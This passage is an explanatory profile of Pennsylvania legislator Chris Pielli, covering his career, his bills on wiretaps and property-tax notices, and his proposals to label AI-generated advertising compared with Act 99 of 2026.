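# Chris Pielli: career, legislative record and artificial intelligence bills

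## Who is Chris Pielli, and what did he do before entering the legislature?

Chris Pielli is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who represents the 156th District in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives. The district is around West Chester, the seat of Chester County, in the suburbs west of Philadelphia. Pielli took office on 3 January 2023 and won a third two-year term in November 2026. Before joining the House, he was the county's recorder of deeds, the official who keeps public records of property ownership and mortgages. Earlier, he practiced law, worked in the county prison and served in the Army. As a legislator, he has introduced several bills on artificial intelligence (AI), including one to label AI-generated advertising.

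### Army, prison and law

Pielli, a native of Brooklyn, New York, turned 60 in January 2026. He graduated from East High School in 1984 and earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Temple University in Philadelphia in 1988. These dates come from *Chris Pielli*, his entry in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' archive of members. The entry also lists service in the Army and Army Reserve from 1989 to 1995, but it doesn't separate the two, so the length of his active duty is unclear. He received two Army Commendation Medals, which the Army gives for meritorious service or achievement.

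While in the Army, Pielli completed the airborne course, which trains paratroopers, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' biography, *About Rep. Chris Pielli*. He also worked as a legal specialist in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. In a March release about a committee post, Pennsylvania House Democrats (2023) wrote that he did this work for six years, which would be his entire service. A legal specialist was an enlisted soldier who did roughly what a paralegal does. The Army's lawyers are officers with law degrees, and Pielli did not have one until 2000.

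After the Army, he returned to West Chester and worked at Chester County Prison, first as a correctional officer and later as a correctional counselor. He attended Temple's Beasley School of Law while working full time, with help from the GI Bill, the federal program that pays for veterans' education, and graduated at 34. Neither biography dates the prison job, but it was probably his full-time job during law school, since the House Democrats describe the two together.

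Pielli spent five years as a part-time public defender for Chester County, representing defendants who could not afford a lawyer. The county also employed him at another time as a prison guard. He built a private practice alongside the defender's job, worked for several law firms and joined the bar in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. He also did court-appointed guardianship work, in which a judge names someone to make decisions for an adult who no longer can. That experience later led to a 2026 state law.

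Pielli also directed the Homeless Veterans Reintegration Program at Chester County OIC, a job-training nonprofit, and won election as a supervisor of West Goshen Township, next to West Chester. Pennsylvania township supervisors sit on the board that passes the township's budget and ordinances and oversees its roads and police. *Chris Pielli*, a campaign page from the Chester County Democrats, also lists a seat on the Democratic state committee and describes him as a "teacher", though the House archive lists no teaching job.

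### The 2019 election

Pielli first ran countywide in November 2019, for recorder of deeds. With all 228 precincts reporting, he had 73,517 votes (53 percent) in the unofficial count, and the Republican, Amber Little-Turner, had 64,799 (46 percent), according to VISTA Today's *Here Are the Election Results in Chester County* (2019).

He won as Democrats took all five of the countywide "row offices" on the ballot (district attorney, sheriff, prothonotary, register of wills and recorder of deeds) and, for the first time, a majority on the three-member board of commissioners that governs the county. *Historic wins for Democrats* (Hoffman, 2019), in the Chester County Press, reported that Republicans had long held the row offices. That fits the county party's description of Pielli as its first recorder of deeds.

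Party loyalty seems to explain much of Pielli's win. Pennsylvania ballots then let a voter choose one party's whole slate with a single mark, and VISTA Today counted 40,939 such votes for the Democrats and 35,370 for the Republicans. That gap of 5,569 is nearly two thirds of Pielli's margin of 8,718. His total also ranked third among those of the five winning Democrats, which ran from 72,282 to 76,251. The results show little sign of either a personal following or a personal weakness.

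Pielli became recorder in January 2020. Some accounts say January 2019, but that was ten months before the election. WHYY's *Taking on the minority-commissioner role in Bucks and Chester counties* (2020) reports that the commissioners elected the same day took their oath on 2 January 2020, and Pennsylvania's other county officers begin their terms in the same month. The date matters for judging his record, because he had only about ten weeks in the job before the pandemic closed public buildings across the state.

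### What a recorder of deeds does

When someone buys a house in Pennsylvania, the county recorder checks the deed, files a permanent copy and indexes it so that anyone can look up who owns the property. The office also records mortgages and the "satisfactions" that prove a borrower has paid one off. In neighboring Delaware County, the office also keeps subdivision plans, powers of attorney, notaries' papers and veterans' discharge papers, and its records go back to 1789, according to the county's *About the Recorder of Deeds*. Buyers and lenders depend on these files. A title insurer, which protects a buyer against someone else's claim to the property, will not cover an unrecorded interest.

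The office also collects money, most of which it passes on. Each sale carries a realty transfer tax, which goes to the state and to the local municipality, school district or both, according to Erie County's recorder page. The state takes 1 percent of the price and the local share is usually another 1 percent, so the tax on a $400,000 house is usually $8,000. The base fee for recording the deed is $13 in every county except Philadelphia and Allegheny, according to Pennsylvania Senate Republicans (2022). Documents that are longer than four pages or name more than four people incur extra charges, and a further $5 goes to improving county records.

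### Pielli's record in the office

The House Democrats' biography credits Pielli with lower filing fees and costs, record revenue, and an office that kept running through the pandemic. It also claims "over $9 million in net County revenue". His own party wrote the biography, and outside evidence supports some of its claims better than others.

The claim about the pandemic is the best supported. In March 2020 the state ordered courthouses to close, which caused trouble for recorders who depended on paper and a public counter. Delaware County shut its office to staff and the public, and planned to send two employees in once a week to check the mail and phone messages. Chester County could take documents online, though reports differ on how ready its system was. WHYY's *No deed, no deal*, which drew on an officer of the Pennsylvania Land Title Association, a trade group, described Chester County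 as "forced to scramble an e-filing system". In the same article Delaware County's recorder, Robert Auclair, said that his was the only county around Philadelphia without such a system, which implies that Chester County already had one. If Auclair was right, Pielli had been in office so briefly that he probably inherited the system from his Republican predecessor, Rick Loughery.

Either way, the Chester County office could not have stopped recording documents for long. By 26 July 2021, it had recorded more than 70 percent as many documents that year as in all of 2020 and nearly as many as in all of 2019, according to the Delaware Valley Journal (2021). Together, these comparisons mean that it handled about a third more documents in 2020, the first pandemic year, than in 2019. Neighboring offices also kept working, though. Montgomery County's recorder said that her office had closed for only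 two days, and Bucks County's said that hers "never stopped collecting fees".

By late July 2021, with 57 percent of the year gone, Pielli's office had collected 72 percent of its total fees for 2020, a pace that would have exceeded the 2020 total by about a quarter. Pielli attributed the surge to increased home sales and very low interest rates, which led homeowners to refinance. Auclair and the Bucks County recorder gave similar explanations, and the numbers were up in all four suburban counties around Philadelphia. Bucks County recorded 60,369 documents in six months, at least 80 percent of what it had handled in any full year from 2017 to 2019. Pielli did not expect the boom to last. "What goes up must come down," he told the Delaware Valley Journal. The housing market produced the record revenue, though the staff deserve credit for keeping pace, since a recorder can lose revenue by letting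 documents pile up.

The $9 million is harder to judge. The figure comes from Pielli's own caucus, the House Democrats, who do not say which years it covers or what they subtracted to reach a "net" figure. The amount is plausible for a large suburban county. Montgomery County, which is bigger, sent $38 million to its schools and municipalities in the first half of 2021 alone. That was mostly money passing through the office, though, while Pielli's figure is for what the county kept.

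The claim of lower fees is the weakest. State law sets the base fee and most of what a recorder adds to it, and local ordinance governs much of the rest, so no recorder can decide alone to charge less for filing a deed. Pielli may have cut smaller charges that the county controls, such as those for copies or online searches, or he may have cut the office's own expenses. The House Democrats don't say which fee fell or by how much. Revenue could still have reached a record despite lower fees, since a large increase in filings would more than make up for a small cut in the fee for each document.

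Pielli left the post on 30 November 2022, the day before newly elected legislators' terms begin under the state constitution. Diane O'Dwyer took over as acting recorder and later began an elected term, the Delaware Valley Journal reported.

### The 2022 election and after

The House seat came open in 2022 because Dianne Herrin, the Democrat who held it, retired. Pielli won it with 18,510 votes (59.6 percent) to 12,537 (40.4 percent) for the Republican, Heidi Vanderwaal. Republicans had represented the district, the 156th, from 1969 to 2007 and again from 2011 to 2017, and Democrats have held it since.

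He took the oath with 25 other first-term Democrats. The swearing-in announcement listed his first-year goals as a living wage and protection for the environment, voting rights, abortion rights, small businesses, veterans and equal treatment under the law, and did not include AI among them (Pennsylvania House Democrats, 2023).

Pielli beat the Republican Kris Vollrath in 2024 with about 56 percent of the vote, and beat him again in November 2026. McGann (2026) wrote in *Democrats sweep, win all county legislative seats* that Democrats won every state legislative seat in Chester County in that election, and that the party had controlled neither the county government nor the legislative delegation between the Civil War and 2017.

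### How a Pennsylvania bill becomes law

Pennsylvania's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 203-member House and a 50-member Senate. Representatives serve two years and senators four, so voters fill every House seat and half of the Senate in each even-numbered year, including 2026 (Hense, 2026, *2026 Pennsylvania General Election Results*). Each legislative session lasts two years, matching the House term. A bill that doesn't pass both chambers within a session lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it under a new number.

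The prime sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it and leads the effort to pass it. Sometimes two or more members, often one from each party, share that role as co-prime sponsors. Other members can show support by adding their names as cosponsors, which commits them to little work.

A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and decides whether the members will vote on it. Many bills never leave committee. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber must consider it on three different days before the final vote. Passage requires a majority of all seats, which is 102 votes in the House or 26 in the Senate. The second chamber then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to agree to the changes. The governor can sign or veto the bill. If the governor does neither, it normally becomes law after ten days. Overriding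 a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A bill that becomes law is called an Act and is numbered by its order among that year's laws, so Act 99 of 2026 is the ninety-ninth of that year.

During Pielli's first two terms, the main obstacle for a House Democrat's bill was the Senate, which Republicans controlled throughout. Democrats won the House 102 to 101 in 2022 and again in 2024, though vacancies kept them from using their first majority until special elections in February 2023. Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, became governor in January 2023. A Democratic bill could pass the House without Republican votes if every Democrat voted for it, but it could not become law unless Republican senators chose to take it up.

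That arrangement ended with the 2026 election. Democrats won the Senate and will control the whole state government for the first time since 1993, according to *New Pennsylvania lawmakers* (Cruz and Morgan, 2026). Three days after the vote, *Lancaster County 41st District race remains unresolved* (White, 2026) reported that Democrats had secured a House majority of at least 12 seats, with one race still undecided. Bills still waiting in the Senate lapsed with the old session on 30 November 2026, before the new majorities could act on them, so Pielli will have to reintroduce his in 2027 if he wants to pursue them.

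## What has Pielli worked on in the Pennsylvania House?

At least two of Pielli's bills became law while Republicans controlled the Senate. One renewed the state's wiretap law in 2023. The other, Act 27 of 2026, lets homeowners name someone else to receive warnings about their unpaid property taxes. Senators also used Act 27 to intervene in a dispute over natural gas worth an estimated $1 billion, which was unrelated to Pielli's original proposal.

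### Committee posts

Pielli became secretary of the House Judiciary Committee in March 2023, two months after taking office, and was still listed in the post in a March 2026 roster from TrackBill, a service that tracks legislation. The secretary has much less power over legislation than the chair, Tim Briggs. The committee's Republicans have their own secretary.

The committee's first business that year included three measures to let survivors of childhood sexual abuse sue after the legal deadline had passed. It approved two House bills and cut a Senate bill down to a constitutional amendment on that subject, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. In September 2026 the committee approved a bill that Malcolm Kenyatta wrote and Pielli cosponsored, to make explicit that law enforcement officers may not come within 100 feet of a polling place on Election Day. Kenyatta said the federal administration's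 conduct had made the bill necessary, the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus (2026) reported.

Pielli joined the Veterans Affairs and Emergency Preparedness Committee in October 2023. That December, the House adopted his resolution honoring the Pennsylvania soldiers of the 28th Infantry Division who fought in the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944. He said the resolution would let the state's veterans department start preparing for the 80th anniversary (Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus, 2024). Resolutions like this one express the view of the House and do not become law.

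It is unclear whether Pielli kept the veterans seat in the 2025–26 session, or whether he has ever sat on the Communications and Technology Committee, which handles many AI bills. In *D’Orsie Announces Committee Assignments* (2025), Rep. Joe D'Orsie, a Republican, called that committee "fledgling" and listed AI among its likely subjects. Pielli did not need a seat there to introduce AI bills, but a seat would have let him vote on them in committee.

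### The 2023 wiretap law

Pennsylvania generally makes it a crime to record a private conversation unless everyone in it consents. The Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance Control Act makes exceptions, including one for investigators who get a judge's approval. The act was going to expire at the end of 2023. Federal law lets state prosecutors seek wiretap orders only where a state statute authorizes them, so Pennsylvania prosecutors would have lost that power.

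Pielli's House Bill 1278 extended the Pennsylvania Wiretap Act to 31 December 2029. It also changed the definition of "oral communication" to lift restrictions on conversations held in front of state parole officers and Department of Corrections police, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *H.B. 1278 would extend Pennsylvania Wiretap Act* (2023). This probably makes it easier for those officers to use body cameras. The summary in LegiScan's *PA HB1278* (2023) also mentions public access and a retention policy for the Department of Corrections, which would fit with this.

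Another change came from Tim Bonner, a Republican from western Pennsylvania. His amendment made it legal to record telemarketers and robocalls without their consent in order to enforce certain consumer protection laws, but only when fraud is suspected, according to CNHI's *Wiretap law renewed, expanded in Pa*.

The House first passed the bill on 16 October 2023, as Open States' *HB 1278* (2023) records. The Senate passed an amended version on 11 December by 40 votes to 8, and the House accepted it the next day by 181 to 22. Governor Josh Shapiro signed it as Act 53 of 2023 on 14 December, 17 days before the old law would have expired.

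Pielli said he understood the benefits of the law "as a former attorney and correctional officer," according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *Pielli' wiretap bill passes PA House*. The deadline probably did more than his advocacy to get the bill through a Republican Senate. Some renewal would likely have passed no matter who sponsored it.

### Act 27 and unpaid property taxes

Pennsylvania counties can sell a home to collect overdue property taxes. As a court-appointed guardianship lawyer, Pielli had clients who lost their homes this way. When the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus (2026) announced the new law, he said some of them had enough money to pay but were too impaired to keep up with the bills.

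Act 27 lets an owner name a second person to receive the warnings. The state's Department of Community and Economic Development must create a form for this. Once an owner files it, the county's tax claim bureau, which collects overdue property taxes, must send its notices to both people. Local taxing districts must do the same, according to the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *Acts Affecting County Government* (2026).

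Pielli's first version of the proposal, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1646* (2023), would have required the second person to be next of kin or a legal representative, such as a guardian, a trustee or an agent under a power of attorney. The owner could cancel the arrangement in writing, and the public could not obtain the form through a records request. Local tax offices and agencies on aging would have stocked paper copies. The second person would have received notices without having to pay the taxes or gaining any new control over the owner's money.

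The 2023 bill covered owners aged 60 or older and, initially, "incapacitated adults", defined so broadly that they included any adult with "a health condition". The House probably removed the second group, since the later title in LegiScan's *PA HB1646* (2024) refers only to older adults. Act 27 appears to be open to owners of any age, since neither its title nor the county commissioners' summary mentions an age limit or a test of incapacity. However, Pielli's announcement described it as an option for older and incapacitated people.

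Act 27 does not help owners who never file the form, and people who struggle with their mail may not file it unless a relative or lawyer helps. The law may also have little effect in Philadelphia and in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, because it amends a 1947 law that set up tax claim bureaus in every other county. Pielli's announcement refers to a "sheriff's sale", but under the 1947 law the bureau runs the sale, not the sheriff.

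The proposal took almost three years to become law. The House passed the first version in March 2024 (Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus, 2024), but it went to a Senate committee that April and lapsed at the end of the session. Pielli tried again in January 2025 with House Bill 96, which passed the House that May by 201 votes to 2. Two Senate committees then approved it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *PA HB96* (2026).

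### The mineral rights amendment

On 11 July 2026, while legislators were rushing to finish the state budget, Senator Gene Yaw added a section on oil and gas to Pielli's bill. Yaw, a Republican from Lycoming County and an ally of the gas industry, won the vote on the amendment 36 to 14. In *State Budget Analysis* (2026), Jen Quinn of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called the amendment "unexpected and controversial". Yaw probably chose Pielli's bill because it already amended the state's tax sale law, and his amendment concerned very old tax sales.

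In Pennsylvania, one person can own the surface of a piece of land while another owns the minerals beneath it. When a county sold undeveloped land for unpaid taxes, the buyer usually got both, even if the minerals had belonged to someone else. Lawyers call this "title washing". A company that owned only the surface could abuse it by skipping its taxes, having an agent buy the land at the tax sale and claiming the minerals too. In the 1890s the state Supreme Court ruled that title washing does not work when the buyer is the same person or company that failed to pay the taxes.

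Heirs of Thomas Proctor relied on that rule. In the 1890s, Proctor and a business partner transferred the surface of some land in northern Pennsylvania but kept the minerals. A lumber company that later owned the surface did not pay its taxes. Its agent bought the land at a tax sale in 1908 and sold it back to the company, which sold it about ten years later to the Pennsylvania Game Commission, the state's wildlife agency. The mineral rights became valuable when shale drilling arrived in the 2000s. In May 2025, the state Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the heirs' trust still owned the minerals under about 400 acres (Caruso, 2026, *Pa. has quietly passed a law undermining a court decision*).

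The Shapiro administration said the ruling could affect up to a million acres of state parks and forests, an estimate the trust dismissed as speculation. Gas companies wanted the law changed because they had leased land whose ownership was now in doubt. The state's Department of Conservation and Natural Resources, which earns roughly $100 million a year from gas drilling, supported the amendment, according to Quinn.

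The Senate passed the amended bill 42 to 8 on 12 July. In the House, a motion to send it back to committee failed on a tie, 101 to 101. The House then accepted the Senate's changes 167 to 35, and Shapiro signed the bill the same day. Only two representatives had voted against Pielli's original proposal, so the mineral rights section and the rush to pass it probably explain most of the opposition. At least 66 members who had voted to send the bill back to committee then voted to pass it. Some of them may have been unwilling to lose the tax notices as well.

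Pielli announced the law the next day. He thanked colleagues in both chambers "for their agreement on this bill" and did not mention the amendment.

Lawyers for the Proctor trust say the law is unconstitutional because it takes property from a family that had already won it in court. The Game Commission argued that Act 27 removed the need for another of its lawsuits against the trust, over about 2,000 acres. At a hearing on that case, Commonwealth Court Judge Stacy Wallace said the speed with which the governor and legislature had acted "really doesn't pass the smell test".

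On 9 November 2026, in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, Pennsylvania Game Commission v. Thomas E. Proctor Heirs Trust* (2026), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania threw out an appeal by the commission because the lower court had not yet issued a final order. The Supreme Court did not address whether Act 27 is constitutional. Even if the trust wins, the tax notices will probably survive, since Pennsylvania courts can usually strike down one part of a law and keep the rest.

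### Business, environment, privacy and utility bills

Pielli's House Bill 1419 would have given both Pennsylvania and out-of-state companies until 4 January 2027 to file their first annual report with the state. The legislature had recently replaced a report due every ten years with the annual one, and out-of-state companies had to file their first by 3 January 2026, a year before Pennsylvania companies. The House passed the bill unanimously in June 2023 and sent it to the Senate, according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus' *Pielli's Title 15 Filing bill passes out of House*.

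On the environment, Pielli sponsored a bill to reduce light pollution and voted for Solar for Schools, a state program that helps schools pay for solar panels. Conservation Voters of PA, an advocacy group, cited both when it endorsed him for reelection. It also expected him to work on banning single-use plastics and making electric vehicles easier to get. Quinn reported that the 2026 budget funded Solar for Schools for a third year.

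Open States also lists Pielli as a sponsor of House Bill 2627 but does not distinguish prime sponsors from cosponsors. The bill would have barred companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers from disclosing customers' genetic data, and set civil penalties for violations. It arrived in the House on 9 October 2024, less than eight weeks before the session ended, and almost certainly lapsed.

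Pielli also introduced a bill on utility profits with Elizabeth Fiedler, a Philadelphia Democrat. He argued that utility shareholders were making record profits while households faced rising costs, and said that the bill would "restore fairness and accountability", according to the Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus (2026). The House Energy Committee approved the bill on 30 September 2026, but with two months left in the session it still had to pass the full House and a Republican Senate, so it had little chance of becoming law that year.

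### The balance of power from January 2027

Pielli will begin his third term with Democrats in control of both chambers and the governor's office. Senator Nikil Saval, a Philadelphia Democrat, said in the Bucks County Beacon interview *Pennsylvania State Senator Nikil Saval on the Midterm’s Populist Blue Wave* (2026) that voters had not elected a Democratic governor, House and Senate together since the late 1970s. He said the party last held the Senate in the early 1990s, but only because a Republican senator briefly switched sides.

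The new majority could matter most for proposals like the utility profits bill, which Republican senators had little reason to take up. It would have made less difference to the wiretap renewal, which faced a deadline, or to the tax notices, which both parties supported before Yaw's amendment.

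## What would Pielli's AI disclosure bill have required, and what became law instead?

Pielli's main AI proposal would have required businesses to label AI-generated content so that consumers could distinguish it from human work. The House passed it in 2024 and a narrower version in 2026, but both stalled in the Republican-controlled Senate. In October 2026, Governor Shapiro instead signed a bill by Senator Nick Pisciottano, an Allegheny County Democrat. That law, Act 99 of 2026, requires a label only when AI-generated content in an advertisement gives a false impression of what is for sale.

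### The case for a label

Pielli had described the idea by late May 2023, five months into his first term, in a memo seeking cosponsors. He wrote that the state "cannot allow a future where people are unaware" of whether they are dealing with a computer program or a person, as quoted in The Pennsylvania Daily Star's *Pennsylvania lawmaker wants AI made content labeled* (2023). He also warned that scammers could use fabricated content to defraud people.

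Pielli presented the bill as a response to a historic change. In PhillyVoice's *Pa. lawmakers propose bills to study artificial intelligence* (2023), he called AI "one of the most important issues in my opinion facing mankind" and said the pursuit of quick profit was distracting people from its long-term downsides. The next year he said he couldn't think of a greater episode in human history, except perhaps the Gutenberg press. In his statements on the bill, he doesn't mention a client, constituent or personal experience that led to it, whereas the tax notice law grew out of his guardianship work.

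By April 2024, Pielli was making a more specific argument about shopping, in Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pielli’s artificial intelligence content disclosure bill passes PA House*. He said the law expects buyers to beware, so they have to judge goods before they pay. They can't do that if they can't tell whether what they are looking at is real. The seller usually knows how the picture was made, and a label would tell the buyer too.

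"Buyer beware" is only part of the law, though. Pennsylvania's consumer protection law has banned deceptive business practices since 1968, so a restaurant that advertises a lobster it doesn't serve is probably breaking the law however it made the picture. Buyers also can't tell from an AI label whether a picture is accurate, because an AI-made image can match the dish closely and a real photograph can make it look better than it is. Pielli's argument is most persuasive for online purchases, where buyers may have little besides the picture to go on.

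### House Bill 1598

Pielli introduced the first bill, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1598* (2023), in August 2023. It would have made it an unfair or deceptive practice under the consumer protection law to "knowingly or recklessly" create, distribute or publish AI-generated content without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. The bill covered text, images, audio, video and "other forms of media".

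Pielli's caucus described the bill as a rule about content for consumer goods, but its text covered trade and commerce in general, not just advertising. It could therefore have applied to a company's blog or an AI-written novel. Anyone who created, distributed or published the content would have been responsible for the disclosure, so an advertising agency and the business that hired it could both have been liable for the same missing label.

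The label would have had to state that AI had generated the content and appear in the same medium as the content when the consumer first saw or heard it. A radio ad would have needed a spoken notice, loud and slow enough to follow. An on-screen notice would have had to stay up long enough to read, and a printed one would have had to contrast with its background.

The bill kept the consumer protection law's exemption for broadcasters, newspapers and internet providers that run a deceptive ad in good faith. Scolforo (2024) reported in *Pennsylvania bill would require companies to tell consumers* that Pielli said the bill's words "knowingly or recklessly" would also help protect news organizations that unwittingly publish AI content.

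Violators would have faced the consumer protection law's existing penalties of up to $1,000 per offense, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads*. Businesses that ignore a court order to stop can be fined $5,000, and the attorney general can ask a court to bar a company from doing business in the state. Consumers can also sue under this law, and a court can triple their damages.

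The House apparently added one more section on 9 April 2024, the day before the final vote. The section, which had little to do with labels, would have stopped defendants from arguing that child sexual abuse material was legal because AI had made it, and would have directed prosecutors to pursue such cases. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* records that a separate law, Senate Bill 1213, extended the state's criminal statutes to AI-made abuse material from 28 December 2024. Pielli therefore had no need to include the section when he tried again.

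Pielli (2024) announced that a House committee had approved the bill 21 to 4 in late March. The full House passed it 146 to 54 on 10 April 2024, with every Democrat in favor and Republicans roughly split. It then went to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee, "where it received no further vote", according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pielli re-introduces artificial intelligence content disclosure bill*.

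### Objections from business and the technology industry

Several critics complained that the bill treated harmless content the same as deceptive content. Craig Williams, a Republican who voted against it in committee, agreed that the state needed AI legislation. But he said in KYW Newsradio's *Pa. House committee approves bill requiring disclaimers on AI-generated content* that a business could face legal action for omitting a disclaimer even if it had told the consumer nothing false. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, a business lobby, made the same point and expected the bill to require labels across "thousands" of ordinary uses of AI.

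Others asked how much AI it takes to make something "AI-generated". Spence Purnell of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told The Pennsylvania Daily Star that people have long used editing software and spellcheck, so a labeling law could cover nearly all media. Margaret Durkin of TechNet, which lobbies for companies such as Meta and Google, asked whether a copywriter would have to disclose help from AI. She also asked how a broadcaster showing AI predictions during a football game would know when a viewer was seeing them for the first time.

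The bill defined AI as tools that use "predictive algorithms to create new content", which probably excludes an ordinary spellchecker, but it set no threshold for work made partly by a person and partly by a machine. Pielli's reply that the bill was "simple" didn't address that gap.

Purnell also argued that consumers could judge a source by its reputation or run suspicious content through detection software. Both approaches leave the checking to the buyer, which is what Pielli objected to, and few people would run a menu photo through detection software before ordering dinner.

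The Chamber also objected to lawsuits by consumers. Fox-Sowell's *Pennsylvania AI disclosure bill advances to state Senate* reported that it feared class actions, and the Chamber later warned that a technical error could lead to a costly suit even if it had harmed nobody. This somewhat overstates the risk, since the consumer protection law lets buyers sue only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A missing label would not be enough by itself. Still, a customer could claim that they would not have bought the product if they had seen a label, and even a weak case costs money to defend.

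### House Bill 95

Pielli's second attempt, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 95* (2025), had almost the same labeling rule as the first bill. It went to the House Communications and Technology Committee on 14 January 2025 and did not receive a vote for nearly 16 months.

On 5 May 2026, the committee voted 26 to 0 to rewrite the bill and then 14 to 12 to approve it, according to LegiScan's *PA HB95*. The rewrite, which Pielli probably accepted, turned the proposal into a separate act on advertising. The new version covered content that AI had "generated or substantially modified", according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Committee advances legislation to set guardrails on AI in healthcare*.

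The amendment gave business groups much of what they had asked for. Speaking for the Chamber, Riggleman (2026) told the committee in *Oppose H.B. 95* that it narrowed the bill to deceptive AI content in ads and expanded the exemptions for publishers acting in good faith. The amendment also gave businesses 365 days to comply, up from 60. The Chamber still opposed the bill because consumers could sue. Violations would still have fallen under the consumer protection law, with the same penalties as before.

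The House passed House Bill 95 on 17 June 2026 by 124 votes to 78. Pielli said the first version had been "proactive", but now "we're playing catch-up with technology". He also repeated his slogan, "If it's AI, it has to say it's AI", in Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pielli’s artificial intelligence content disclosure bill approved by Pa. House*. If the Chamber's account of the amendment is right, the slogan described his original proposal better than the amended one, because an ad that used AI without misleading anyone would probably no longer have needed a label.

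The bill reached the Senate Communications and Technology Committee on 22 June. LegiScan lists no later action, and the bill almost certainly lapsed when the session ended on 30 November.

### Why Republican support fell

Democrats held at most 102 House seats in each session, so at least 44 Republicans voted for the 2024 bill. At least 22 voted for House Bill 95 in 2026, and the true number was probably close to that. The 2024 bill's original sponsors included a Republican, Mike Jones, while all 34 of House Bill 95's sponsors were Democrats.

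The drop is surprising because the 2026 bill required less of businesses. The Chamber's opposition alone cannot explain the drop, since the Chamber had also opposed the 2024 bill. The section on child sexual abuse material may have won some Republican votes in 2024 because a vote against it would have been hard to defend. But the bill had cleared committee 21 to 4 before the House apparently added that section.

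A likelier reason is that Republicans had an alternative by June 2026. Pisciottano's Senate Bill 806 had passed a Senate committee unanimously on 6 May, the day after the 14 to 12 vote on Pielli's bill, as Pennsylvania Senate Democrats' *AI Transparency* (2026) announced. Like Pielli's bill, it required labels, but it did not let consumers sue for violations. At least 61 Republicans voted for it on the House floor in October, almost three times as many as probably supported House Bill 95. That suggests many of them objected less to labels than to how Pielli's bill would have enforced them.

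### Act 99 of 2026

Pisciottano's bill started out much closer to Pielli's. When he introduced it in June 2025, it would also have amended the consumer protection law, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The site listed several Republican cosponsors, including Elder Vogel and Michele Brooks.

In May 2026, an amendment made the bill a separate act and left enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys. Riggleman (2026), in *Support Amendment*, told senators that this made it "significantly more workable" for business. The Senate approved the bill 48 to 2 in June, and the House followed 163 to 40 on 7 October. Shapiro signed it on 22 October, and it takes effect on 21 December 2026.

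The law applies to ads that use "synthetic content", which is content that AI generated or significantly modified. An advertiser may not knowingly, recklessly or willfully run such an ad without a label if the ad creates a false impression of the "nature, origin or authenticity" of the goods or services. The law exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism, anything evidently fictional and text-only content. Courts can impose a civil fine of up to $3,000, plus attorney fees and court costs, and can order an advertiser to stop. These details come from Stanciuc (2026), *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*.

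Act 99's rules for the label look much like Pielli's. Both require the label to appear the first time consumers see the content and in the same medium as the content. Their standards for sound, screen time and print are also similar, and both mention point-of-sale displays and brochures. Pisciottano introduced his bill five months after House Bill 95, so he may have borrowed from Pielli's draft, or both may have used the same model. Act 99 also requires the label to be permanent or very hard to remove where technically feasible.

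Pielli almost certainly voted for Senate Bill 806, though his individual vote is unclear. He did vote, because the 163 to 40 count includes all 203 members of the House. It is also unclear whether he commented on the bill. The law gave him part of what he had wanted since 2023, but it left out the general right to know that he had first proposed.

### A restaurant ad under each version

Before Shapiro signed the law, diners had accused several Philadelphia-area restaurants of using AI images in signs, social media posts and ads, and some of the restaurants denied it, according to WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026).

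Suppose a restaurant advertises its crab cakes with a picture generated entirely by AI. House Bill 95 as Pielli introduced it would have required a label, even if the picture was accurate. Whether Act 99 requires one depends on the meaning of "false". If a realistic picture of a plate that never existed is enough to create a false impression, the restaurant needs a label. If the picture must also misrepresent the food, the restaurant needs a label only when it does, for example by showing the crab cakes at twice their real size. The amended House Bill 95 would probably have raised the same question.

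If the restaurant photographs its real crab cakes and uses AI only for the background, Pielli's original bill would still have required a label, because the background is AI-generated. Act 99 probably would not require one if the background is a plain marble counter, since customers learn nothing about the food from it. A waterfront terrace that the restaurant doesn't have is different, because the setting is part of what a restaurant sells. A fishing harbor might also mislead customers about where the crab came from.

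Pielli's original bill would have required a label on a text-only, AI-written description of the crab cakes, but Act 99 exempts it.

### Doubts about the new law

Supporters of Act 99 have described it as requiring far more disclosure than its text does. Governor Shapiro wrote on Facebook that any ad using AI "must make that crystal clear", and Pisciottano told a reporter that AI-generated ads would have to carry a disclaimer. But Pisciottano also told WHYY that the law is "specific to AI-generated content that creates a false consumer perception", which is closer to the text.

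Libby O'Neill of the law firm Loeb & Loeb sees a deeper problem in the word "false". An ad that misrepresents a product is probably already illegal under state and federal law, she wrote in the firm's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), and a label would not make it legal. On the narrow reading, then, the law mostly requires labels on ads that are probably already illegal, and a label could look like an admission that the ad is misleading. The law would have more effect on the broad reading, but O'Neill doesn't think the text clearly supports that reading. One senator objected that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording.

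Enforcement could also be difficult. A prosecutor would have to show that AI made or significantly changed the image, that the ad gave a false impression and that the advertiser acted at least recklessly. A restaurant might say that it bought the image from a designer and did not know AI was used. WHYY reported that it was still unclear who would be responsible for an unlabeled ad.

Few prosecutors are likely to spend much time on a single menu photo when the fine is at most $3,000. Pielli's bill would have let consumers bring a case themselves, but Act 99 does not. Consumers can still sue under the consumer protection law if a deceptive picture cost them money, because Act 99 leaves other legal remedies in place.

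## What other AI measures has Pielli backed?

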